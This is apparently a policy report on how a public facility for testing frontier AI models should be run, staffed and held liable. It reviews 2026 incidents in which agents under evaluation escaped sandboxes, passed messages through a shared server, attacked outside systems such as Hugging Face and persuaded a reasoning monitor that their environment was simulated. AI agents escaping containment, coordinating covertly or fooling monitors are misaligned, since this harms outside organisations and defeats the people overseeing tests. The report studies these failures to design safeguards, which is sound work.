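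Security specialists criticised Irregular's account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for fixes, and set no criteria for checking improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. His criticism is fair, and AISI's account, which gives counts and times, shows that an evaluator can publish more without revealing anything dangerous. However, The Record wrongly reported that Irregular had not said whether affected outsiders had been told. Irregular had said that it ensured they were.

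Meta disclosed the least. It confirmed the incident after The Information had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dated the confirmation to Wednesday 5 August and quoted a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular told Reuters, in a story carried by Shepparton News, that this was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had already disclosed.

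Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask for a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the activity, contacted Irregular and notified the victim (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked who could approve a test with reduced safeguards and whether Meta's staff had watched the evaluation live. A sponsor should be able to get these answers from its operator within a day, so the two should agree before testing starts on who keeps the records.

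Sharing a contractor made the original fault more damaging, because one insecure environment affected three developers. Each developer could see only its own tests. Only Irregular was in a position to notice a pattern across all of them, but it did not act until a customer raised the issue. Sharing did help with the response, because Irregular could disable the scenario once and warn its other customers. It contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic.

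A public facility could concentrate this risk further. If the example facility ran all 40 of its yearly evaluations on the same sandbox software, one wrong setting could expose every developer's model. The sponsor would need someone outside the operator to test that software, since no developer would see enough of it to do so.

### The warning that OpenAI's response team missed

An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search. During internal evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

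OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that some staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents getting unauthorized internet access and exchanging messages through a shared server. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because heavy agent activity had crashed that server. It closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations then resumed, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet.

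Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

This resembles the laboratories' habit of leaving known problems unresolved. The security team fixed the fault it could see and restarted work without checking whether anyone else had reported a related problem. A shared incident log might have been enough for staff to connect the May observation with the July outage, if they had felt free to write in it.

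### How long discovery and disclosure took

AISI's containment within an hour and OpenAI's disclosure within two days are both impressive. But both times are measured from discovery, and the incident began earlier for the people and companies affected.

| Case | Activity began | Discovery | Public disclosure | Time to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July, through general security monitoring | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days |
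| Anthropic and Irregular, first three incidents | April, for the earliest | 24 July, in a search of past runs | 30 July | About 3 months, for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic and Irregular, fourth incident | January | August, while staff gathered transcripts for METR | 9 September | About 7 months | 9 to 39 days |
| OpenAI and Irregular | Not disclosed | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | 4 August | Unknown | 6 days |
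| Meta and Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August, after a press report | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May for internet access; 9 July for the first outside system | 19 July, through a security alert | 21 July | 54 days from internet access; 10 days from the first break-in | 2 days |

Where the dates are known, the organisations mostly published incidents within a week of discovering them. They took much longer to discover the incidents, and were slowest when discovery depended on someone reviewing old transcripts. A sponsor that wants to shorten the time from incident to publication should spend more on detecting incidents than on announcing them faster.

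Publishing quickly made Anthropic's account less accurate. In July the company wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't act as their developers intend. In September it withdrew that emphasis and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. An early report is still useful if it is clearly provisional and the organisation corrects it as openly as Anthropic did.

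The people affected by an incident need to hear about it sooner than the public. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact organisations whose systems its models had entered. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that an OpenAI model was involved, six days after discovery and one day before publishing. If other testers were running the same model with the same settings, OpenAI lost most of a week in which it could have warned them. An operator should have a named person who can notify those affected at any hour, whoever is eventually liable for the damage.

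### What METR's reviews cover

An outside investigation of the Hugging Face case appeared on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two. A correction this large is a good reason not to leave an organisation to investigate itself.

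The review is less useful for judging OpenAI's management, because it dealt with the agents' behaviour and Wijk and colleagues limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the team's observation in late May and the alert on 19 July.

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published an investigation of the Anthropic or AISI incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, which gives METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident too and was still working out the scope.

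METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 20 October, but on a different subject. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, the new terms give METR's researchers access to internal systems comparable to an employee's, so later reviews may be more thorough.

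METR also runs its own evaluations and faces some of the same hazards. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, though attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. METR understands the technical work well because it runs evaluations itself, but a sponsor investigating a serious incident might still want to add someone with experience of industrial accidents, who would ask about staffing, deadlines and who knew what.

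### Rules for running dangerous tests

AISI (2026) concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. No single precaution would have stopped every case. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but AISI had left the connection open on purpose, and OpenAI's models found unknown flaws in a system meant to contain them. An operator therefore needs several rules that work independently.

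1. **Check isolation before each run.** A script inside the sandbox should try to reach an outside address that the operator controls, and the run should start only if every attempt fails. The operator and the developer should both sign a short record of what the environment is supposed to allow. Anthropic now expects its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. Staff should also repeat the search for real companies and domains that match fictional targets, because people register new ones all the time.

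2. **Justify any internet access in writing.** AISI has adopted this rule. Irregular has a point that some tests become unrealistic without a connection, since real attackers use the internet. But if agents only need to download tools, staff can copy those tools into the sandbox beforehand. The server that holds the copies must not have its own live connection. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through exactly such a server, which could fetch software packages from outside.

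3. **Monitor live, with the power to stop a run.** Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, longer than any one person's shift. The monitor should be able to end a run automatically and alert someone on call, including at weekends. It should watch network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read reasoning after a run, they missed one of its incidents because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

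4. **Confirm that the task can be solved within the rules.** In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Evaluators need problems that current models cannot solve, so a model's success cannot be the standard. The task's author or another expert should complete it in the same environment, and the agent should have a permitted way to give up. Instructions should forbid internet use outright, because a statement that there is no internet may turn out to be false.

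5. **Set a date for revisiting each risk judgement.** When managers accept a risk, they should record who accepted it, for which models, and when the approval expires. Three months is a reasonable limit, which at the example facility would cover about ten evaluations. Approval should lapse sooner if a markedly more capable model arrives or another tester reports a relevant incident. Under this rule, AISI's approval of open internet access would have lapsed on 21 July, when OpenAI published, and staff would have needed a fresh decision before starting their runs on the 25th.

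## Choosing who runs the facility

The sponsor of a testing facility can staff it with government employees, set up a nonprofit federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), give the work to an existing national laboratory or hire a private testing company. The operator must attract people who could earn far more at a developer. It must also be independent enough of developers to report bad news about their models, and independent enough of the sponsor to report news that embarrasses officials. The sponsor must be able to replace an operator that does the job badly, but this conflicts with the operator's independence because a sponsor that can easily replace the operator can also easily pressure it.

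### Government staff

AISI's record is the best argument for doing the work in-house. Its own employees test the most advanced models, and when its agents attacked outsiders in July, it published a detailed account within a week of finding out. Officials can also redirect a government unit without renegotiating a contract, and the unit's staff can help write and enforce rules, which a contractor may not do.

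Pay is the main difficulty. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most US government workers, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The gap may widen, since President Trump formally proposed in August 2026 to freeze most federal pay for 2027. The federation uses the salary figures to argue for a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), so it has a reason to stress them, but few people would dispute that the gap is large.

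The same proposal mentions that researchers' shares in private companies further complicate hiring them into government. That complication is useful here, because people who own part of a developer should not test its models, whoever employs them. An outside operator should therefore adopt the same restriction.

Developers do not pay government testers, but they decide whether to give those testers access to their models. NIST received major new models before and after their release under its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Dependence on developers' permission is a weakness for any operator as long as access is voluntary.

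Government staff have the least independence from the sponsor because it employs them. Ministers control the budget and can replace a director at short notice, and the White House's influence over CAISI shows how close political control can be. Replacing the whole unit is harder because no rival bidder is ready to take over its work.

### A nonprofit FFRDC

The federation's proposal makes the best case for an FFRDC. The Commerce Department would sponsor a National AI Laboratory that could recruit outside the civil service's hiring rules and let its researchers publish. Some senior people already leave AI companies for universities at much lower salaries to get that freedom. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, has roughly 700 staff and a budget of about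 $130 million. The example facility would fall between the two.

FFRDCs also come with rules on independence that the other arrangements lack. The current rules are in subpart 35.4 of *FAR Overhaul*, which replaces section 35.017, though recent proposals still cite the old section. GSA, which handles much federal purchasing, describes the policies as retained in plainer language. The Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has required its contracting officers to use the new text since 1 February 2026. The FAR Council took comments on the proposed formal version until 19 October, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

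The rules affect an AI testing facility in several ways:

- An FFRDC must operate "in the public interest with objectivity and independence" and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It must also be free of organisational conflicts of interest, which arise when an organisation's other business could bias its work.
- It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot supply the work.
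- The sponsoring agreement must state whether the FFRDC may take work from anyone else, and on what terms. The rules define such a "nonsponsor" as any other organisation, inside or outside the federal government, that pays for specific work.
- Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the FFRDC, whether somebody else could do the work, and whether the FFRDC has kept its objectivity and controlled its costs. The head of the agency must approve the decision.
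- To found one, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot meet the need and publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action. It must also have enough expertise available to evaluate the FFRDC's work.

The expertise requirement is probably the most important one for an agency that sponsors AI tests. The agency cannot lawfully set up an FFRDC to replace all its own specialists, because it needs some of them to judge the work it is buying. The federation suggests that CAISI could oversee the new laboratory.

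A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has limited independence from its sponsor. One agency provides most or all of its money, sees all its affairs and decides at least every five years whether to continue the relationship. If the agency ends the relationship, it must offer the FFRDC to other agencies or phase it out. In practice, agencies may do this less often than the rules suggest. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns about how openly agencies consider alternatives when they renew, and about FFRDCs drifting beyond their missions.

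Setting up an FFRDC also takes time. NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract award in September 2014. The example facility would complete about 57 evaluations in that time. Defense, Homeland Security and NASA must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending certain defense funds on a new FFRDC.

### An existing national laboratory

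A national laboratory could start much sooner because it already has guards, secure computers and staff with security clearances. Its biologists and weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon. For nuclear weapons, hardly anyone outside the laboratories is legally allowed to know enough to make that judgment, so a sponsor that needs a classified nuclear test will have to use a laboratory, even if another organization runs its main facility.

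The laboratories' AI work has a different purpose, however. The federation points out that programmes at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. An outside agency would also need the Energy Department's agreement. Under department rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, laboratory contractors may accept work from nonsponsors only through mechanisms the department has approved. If that agency were the Commerce Department, it might also struggle to show that private companies could not supply the tests, because several already sell them.

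The greatest weakness is that the operator would be hard to remove. The example facility's $60 million would have been less than 4 percent of Los Alamos's budget in 2003, and would be a smaller share today. An energy secretary is unlikely to replace the operator of a nuclear weapons laboratory because of poor AI evaluations. The agency paying for the tests could take its money elsewhere only if another qualified tester exists. A large laboratory with many programmes can therefore ignore a small sponsor's reasonable complaints as easily as it can resist pressure from that sponsor.

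### A private testing company

A company can pay market salaries, offer shares and buy equipment without waiting for an annual appropriation. One company, Irregular, already runs thousands of simulations for a new model in two or three days. A company is also easier to remove than an operator under any of the other arrangements. A sponsor could hire two companies on one-year contracts, give both the same model to evaluate and drop the one that did worse.

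The company's other customers are a problem, because Irregular's clients included the developers whose models a public facility would need to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on developers' own evaluations or on testers that developers select. This describes the private market fairly but overstates the case, since AISI and CAISI test models too. Even if a sponsor pays for one test, the company still has a reason to please a developer that may pay for many more.

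The sponsor could bar the company from working for developers during the contract and for a year or two afterwards. Bidders would lose much of their market, so they would charge more, and some companies would not bid. Another possible remedy is to have a neutral body assign auditors to developers.

| Operator | Skill and pay | Independence from developers | Independence from sponsor | Ease of removal |
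|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Public mission, but pay caps in the US | Strong on money; depends on voluntary access | Weak | Easy to replace the director, hard to replace the unit |
| Nonprofit FFRDC | Flexible pay and freedom to publish | Strong if the agreement bars developers' money | Moderate; one agency usually pays | Possible at each renewal, but uncommon |
| National laboratory | Excellent for nuclear and biological questions | Mixed, because of research partnerships | Strong against a small outside sponsor | Very hard |
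| Private testing company | Market pay and existing tools | Weak unless it gives up developers as clients | Fairly strong if it has other clients | Easy if a competitor exists |

A nonprofit FFRDC overseen by a small group of government experts seems the best choice for a permanent facility. It deals with the pay problem while keeping developers' money out. But the history of Los Alamos suggests that this depends more on what the sponsor writes into the agreement than on the operator's nonprofit status.

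### Los Alamos under three operators

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 until 2006. In fiscal year 2003 it could earn a fee of at most $8.7 million, about half of 1 percent of the laboratory's $1.65 billion budget, and $3.5 million of that fee was guaranteed, according to GAO's *Mission Support Challenges Remain at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004). Having a public university run the laboratory for a modest fee did not make it safe. In 1997 the Energy Department added a special right to end the contract if the university failed to improve in several areas, including protection of workers and the public. The department was satisfied with the improvements and continued the contract.

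In January 2001, despite calls to open the work to other bidders, NNSA extended the university's contract. Officials believed that clearer targets and incentive fees would solve the problems. By summer 2002, Los Alamos staff faced allegations of fraud involving government purchase cards, and the laboratory was soon working through more than 600 corrective actions. The university had run the laboratory for sixty years when the energy secretary announced in April 2003 that he would open the contract to other bidders once it expired. Congress required a competition that December, before the 2004 shutdown. NNSA then paid the university a fee of $2.9 million for the shutdown year, less than the guaranteed part of its 2003 fee.

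A for-profit company formed by the university, Bechtel and two other firms took over in June 2006. By fiscal year 2014 it could earn about $63 million, roughly seven times the university's maximum in 2003. The 2013 pause and the 2014 drum rupture both happened under its management, and NNSA withheld about 90 percent of its fee for 2014. The company also didn't earn enough extra contract years through its ratings, and NNSA put the work out to competition again.

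Triad, which is made up of the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organization Battelle, has run Los Alamos National Laboratory since November 2018. Its members are nonprofits, but it earns a performance fee. The National Nuclear Security Administration generally rated its early years Very Good, while the Government Accountability Office found in a 2022 review that its early safety record was mixed.

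A comparison of these three periods cannot show that for-profit operation made the laboratory worse or that nonprofit operation helped it recover. The University of California took part in all three, and most employees kept their jobs and worked in the same buildings when the operator changed. The maximum fee rose when the for-profit operator took over, so nobody can separate the effect of the higher fee from that of the profit motive. The laboratory's tasks and NNSA's oversight changed too. Operators also tend to be replaced after unusually bad years, so the next one will often look better even if it manages no differently.

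The comparison does show that nonprofit status is not enough to keep a laboratory safe. The university was a nonprofit throughout the 2004 shutdown and the years of warnings before it.

### The proposal to use FFRDCs under Executive Order 14409

The most specific US proposal for contractor testing of frontier models concerns Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's main provisions on testing require the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework for government access to the most capable models, called "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing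 the models to other trusted partners.

The director of the National Security Agency, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, makes the key determination after consulting other officials. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that this gives the power to the security agencies rather than the civilian office that has run the government's frontier AI tests. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory licence.

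Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, objected to the arrangement on 9 October in the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA helps write the benchmark and its director decides which models exceed it, so no outsider can catch an error. The government might mistakenly delay a harmless model at the developer's expense, or let a dangerous one through without safeguards. Liu also expects some developers to stay away if they cannot check whether the government applies a secret standard consistently.

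Her objection is sound, although the NSA shares the first job with two other bodies. The order is also unclear about whether the director's determination concerns the threshold itself or individual models. Either way, the same agency has a large part in both jobs.

Liu would have the Defense Department assign the testing to FFRDCs that it already sponsors. She names four: a MITRE center for national security engineering, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. Her process has five steps:

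1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department gives an FFRDC the task.
3. The FFRDC tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs and copies of the code.
4. It reports for each standard that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined. It also explains its methods and the limits of the test.
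5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" result is useful because a tester limited to pass or fail will sometimes have to guess. Liu models the separation of testing from the decision on FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Accredited outside assessors examine a service, and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. However, cloud companies generally hire and pay their assessors, so FedRAMP is a precedent for separating assessors from officials but not from the companies they assess.

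Liu concedes that adding another organisation to the process would take more time and money. In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, she estimates $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The FFRDCs would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At the midpoints of both ranges, each evaluation in later years would cost about $1.6 million, close to the example facility's $1.5 million. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from its FFRDCs. She calls the staffing estimate "very general and hypothetical", but the cost looks manageable for a department of that size. The extra coordination may be a bigger problem, because the whole access period lasts at most 30 days.

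She is less convincing about GAO's past criticism of FFRDCs, which she summarises as weak oversight, contracts without competition, mission creep and poor contract management. She sees these as problems of governance and cost that do not significantly reduce technical capacity or the quality of the work. But weak oversight at Los Alamos contributed to stoppages of ten months and then more than three years, and technical staff cannot do their work in a facility that is shut.

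Liu's proposal also separates the roles less than it seems to. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors all four FFRDCs, and the NSA is the main sponsor of the Institute for Defense Analyses center. That center would be checking models for the director of the agency that funds it. Liu acknowledges that the department and the NSA director would remain central, and argues only that the conflict is smaller when another organisation produces the test record. She is right, but the conflict would be smaller still if an agency outside the Defense Department chose and paid the assessor.

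The public would learn little more than it does now. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but leaves the public uninformed. Liu's FFRDC reports would be classified too. The policy has also kept changing. On 29 September the White House announced another AI order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later the administration had still not published its AI framework, so it was unclear which models were covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

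### Whether FFRDCs have a stake in the result

Liu's case for FFRDCs depends on her claim that they "do not hold a stake in the outcome". She reasons that their agreements restrict outside work and the sponsoring agency funds them, so a developer cannot threaten their income. Her claim is mostly right about direct payment for a test, but too strong as a general statement.

The acquisition rules do not forbid an FFRDC from taking a developer's money. They leave it to the sponsoring agreement to say whether the FFRDC may do outside work, and their ban on competing for federal contracts does not apply to the parent organisation. In March 2025, OpenAI chose MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, as one of the universities to share $50 million in research grants, computing and access to its models. If a university's president values such support, the laboratory's managers could know this without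 being told.

Even the restricted part has exceptions. The Department of War lets all but MITRE's of the four FFRDCs that Liu names respond to solicitations for programmes that promote research, development or technology transfer. It also limits funding for FFRDCs whose board members sit on the boards of for-profit defense contractors, unless there is an approved conflict-of-interest policy. The limit does not cover an evaluator who owns shares in a developer or hopes to work for it.

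Research partnerships create a subtler conflict of interest. In 2024 staff at the Software Engineering Institute published a paper with OpenAI on how to evaluate language models for cybersecurity work. Such collaboration is valuable because it is hard to become expert in testing these models without talking to the people who build them. The national laboratories have closer ties. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, and in December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to use AI in research. A laboratory that depends on a developer's model for its research would have something to lose from a public dispute with that developer.

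MITRE has a different interest, in AI adoption. In December 2025 NIST committed $20 million to two centers, one for AI in manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. MITRE operates both in partnership with industry and academia, and describes their purpose as driving US competitiveness and AI adoption (MITRE, 2025). The centers will also develop evaluations, but an organization that succeeds when companies adopt AI has some reason to prefer findings that encourage adoption. This is not evidence that MITRE would bias a result, but because of it a sponsor should ask MITRE to separate the people who promote AI tools from those who test frontier models.

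When access is voluntary, every operator also has a stake in keeping developers in the scheme. An FFRDC funded for 30 evaluations needs developers to submit models, and Liu herself expects them to leave a scheme whose burdens outweigh its benefits to them. If two large developers withdrew, the FFRDC might have to lay off staff, even though neither developer had paid it anything.

A sponsor can reduce an operator's conflicts of interest even if no candidate is free of them. The agreement should bar the operator from taking developers' money and require it to disclose any that its parent organisation receives. Evaluators should give up shares in developers and wait for a fixed period before joining a company whose model they tested. The sponsor should also guarantee the facility's basic funding for a year or two regardless of how many developers take part.

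### Existing centers and pending bills

The MITRE centers show that a civilian agency can hire a nonprofit for AI work without founding a new institution. MITRE already operated NIST's cybersecurity FFRDC, and NIST built on that relationship. The centers are a weaker precedent for dangerous-capability tests, since neither exists to decide whether a frontier model is too risky to release.

The National Science Foundation's new AI research operations center is less similar to an evaluation facility. Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the center will widen researchers' access to computing power and other resources. Its operator will allocate a resource that researchers want, and will face little of the pressure that comes with an unwelcome risk finding. The center could still provide a testing facility with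 computing power that does not belong to a developer.

Congress could provide clearer authority, but sponsors should not plan on it yet. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create an evaluation programme for advanced AI at the Energy Department, which would make the national laboratories a natural choice. By 24 August 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not reached a committee session to amend and vote on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was then pressing for that session to take place in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require tests of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that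 covers security testing of frontier models. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

Until a law passes, a US sponsor could start with a one-year pilot at an existing FFRDC, an option that Liu also suggests. The pilot should have its own budget and a short list of models, and the sponsor should pay a second tester to repeat some of the work. That would keep an alternative operator in practice before the first renewal. Some signs would suggest that the choice is going wrong:

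- The operator or its parent begins to receive more money from developers whose models it tests.
- Several evaluators leave for the same developer within a year.
- The sponsor has lost the specialists who could challenge a test result.
- At renewal, officials cannot name another organisation that could take over.

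## Writing liability, penalties and an end date into the contract

When an accident at a contractor-run nuclear site harms the public, the US government pays most of the bill. It can then fine the operator, cut its fee or replace it, although Congress has limited the fines for nonprofits. Almost none of this law would apply to a facility that tests AI models, so the sponsor and operator would have to agree in their contract on who pays for harm and how the operator can be penalized.

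### Government indemnity for nuclear accidents

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the Energy Department must give one to every contractor whose work could cause a nuclear accident that harms the public. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, works like this:

- The department must keep signing these agreements until the end of 2065.
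- It may require the contractor to carry insurance, which pays first.
- Above that amount the government pays up to $10 billion for each accident, adjusted for inflation. The sum includes legal costs that the department approves.
- Everyone the agreement covers, taken together, owes no more than the insurance and the indemnity combined. If the damage is greater, Congress undertakes to review the accident and do what is necessary to compensate the public.

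The main reason for the system is that a large accident could bankrupt the operator and leave injured people with nothing, as Brown (2021) argues on behalf of energy contractors. He adds that Congress wanted to draw private companies into nuclear work. His clients benefit from the indemnity, but his point about bankruptcy is valid regardless. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) recommended leaving the coverage unchanged inside the United States and extending it to more work abroad.

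One objection to indemnifying an operator is that it then has less reason to prevent harm. According to testimony to the United States Senate in 2002, the department's indemnity had no evident limit even for wilful or reckless misconduct, whereas procurement rules limited indemnity for defence contractors in such cases. A sponsor can avoid this gap by paying the victims in every case and then recovering the money from an operator that behaved recklessly.

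Price-Anderson covers nuclear accidents, so it would not cover a hospital's losses if an AI agent broke into its network, even if the agent was running at a national laboratory. The Department of Energy has rules for general contract indemnities, separate from its *Nuclear Indemnification of DOE Contractors*, and a 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets some agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks in defence work. Without special authority, however, a US agency generally cannot promise to pay unlimited claims, because the Antideficiency Act bars it from committing money that Congress has not provided. A civilian sponsor would have to ask Congress for that authority or cap the indemnity at an amount it can afford.

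### Fines and the nonprofit exemption

In 1988, Congress created fines for breaking nuclear safety rules, in the same law that required the Department of Energy to indemnify its contractors. The U.S. Code allows up to $100,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The department raises the maximum every year for inflation (Department of Energy, 2025). Subcontractors and suppliers are liable too. When setting a fine, officials must consider how serious the violation was and the operator's record and ability to pay.

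The 1988 law exempted seven named operators from fines: the University of California, the University of Chicago, Princeton, Battelle, two associations of universities, and AT&T, which ran Sandia. AT&T was a for-profit company, so nonprofit status was not the only reason for the exemptions. According to Jones (2001), in *Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations*, the main reason was that the laboratories' operators received no fee at the time, so they would have had to pay fines from their own assets and might have stopped running the laboratories. In 1993 the department extended the exemption to all nonprofit educational institutions.

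Jones, a director at GAO, told Congress that this reason no longer applied because nearly all the operators now earned fees. By February 2001 the department had assessed more than $5.5 million in penalties in 57 cases. The exemption prevented it from collecting $1.8 million of that, including $605,000 for the 2000 plutonium leak at Los Alamos.

In August 2005, Congress replaced the exemption with a cap that limits a nonprofit's fines to the total fees it receives under the contract in a one-year period chosen by the energy secretary. Operators with older contracts kept the exemption until those contracts ended. The cap helped some nonprofits, such as Brookhaven's operator at the time, which was not an educational institution and had previously faced unlimited fines. The cap applies only if none of an operator's net earnings benefit a private individual or a for-profit company, so a university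 that shares its profits with an engineering firm would probably not qualify.

The department also may not both fine an operator and cut its fee for the same worker-safety violation. This restriction appears in the U.S. Code's *Worker health and safety rules for Department of Energy nuclear facilities*, and the Department of Energy's *Worker safety and health* repeats it in the department's purchasing rules. The restriction does not cover security violations, for which the U.S. Code allows fines and also requires contracts to provide for fee cuts.

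| Rule broken | Maximum fine per violation, before inflation | Fee cut as well? | Limit for a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | $100,000 | No ban in the statute | Fees paid in one year |
| Security of classified or sensitive information | $100,000 | Yes, contracts must allow for it | Fees paid in that fiscal year |
| Worker safety | $70,000 | No, the department must choose | Fees paid in that fiscal year, counting fines and fee cuts together |

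There is little evidence that the fines prevent accidents. The average fine assessed up to 2001 was under $100,000, and even the $605,000 assessed against Los Alamos was less than 0.05 percent of the laboratory's annual budget. Jones defended the programme mainly because its reviewers were relatively independent, somebody followed up on the repairs, and the public could read the results. A sponsor of AI tests could get most of those benefits by publishing a notice of each serious violation, with or without a fine.

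### An operator with little to lose

Under the nonprofit cap, the operator of the example facility could pay at most $1.2 million a year in fines, and less if the sponsor had already withheld part of its fee. A ten-month stoppage could cost the sponsor up to $50 million. Even the full $1.2 million would not hurt anyone the way a loss hurts shareholders, because nonprofit operators spend their fees on more research and on costs the government won't reimburse.

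The department's own contracts limit some other liabilities in the same way. In a 2025 draft contract for Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory in Virginia, the Department of Energy's *Special Contract Requirements* cap a nonprofit's yearly liability for certain property losses and legal claims at 1.25 times the largest fee available. The cap would be $1.5 million at the example facility.

The draft also requires the operator to be a separate company that only runs the laboratory. Such a company has few assets, so each parent organisation must guarantee its performance, and the department can pursue any one of them for the whole obligation. This works when the parents are universities or engineering firms. A new nonprofit founded to test AI models may have no parent, and a guarantee from an AI developer would compromise its independence.

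Larger fines would not solve this, because a nonprofit without reserves would pay them by cutting the staff who run the tests, or would close. The contract is worth far more to the operator than the fee, because it is the operator's main reason to exist. GAO also notes that federal agencies consider past performance when they award later contracts.

### Brookhaven's operator, dismissed in 1997

The Energy Department dismissed the operator of Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, over a leak that posed little danger to the public. The operator, Associated Universities, was a nonprofit founded by nine universities and had run the laboratory since 1947. In January 1997 laboratory staff reported that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was in the groundwater at levels well above the drinking-water limit. It came from a research reactor's spent-fuel pool, which had been leaking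 6 to 9 gallons a day, possibly for twelve years.

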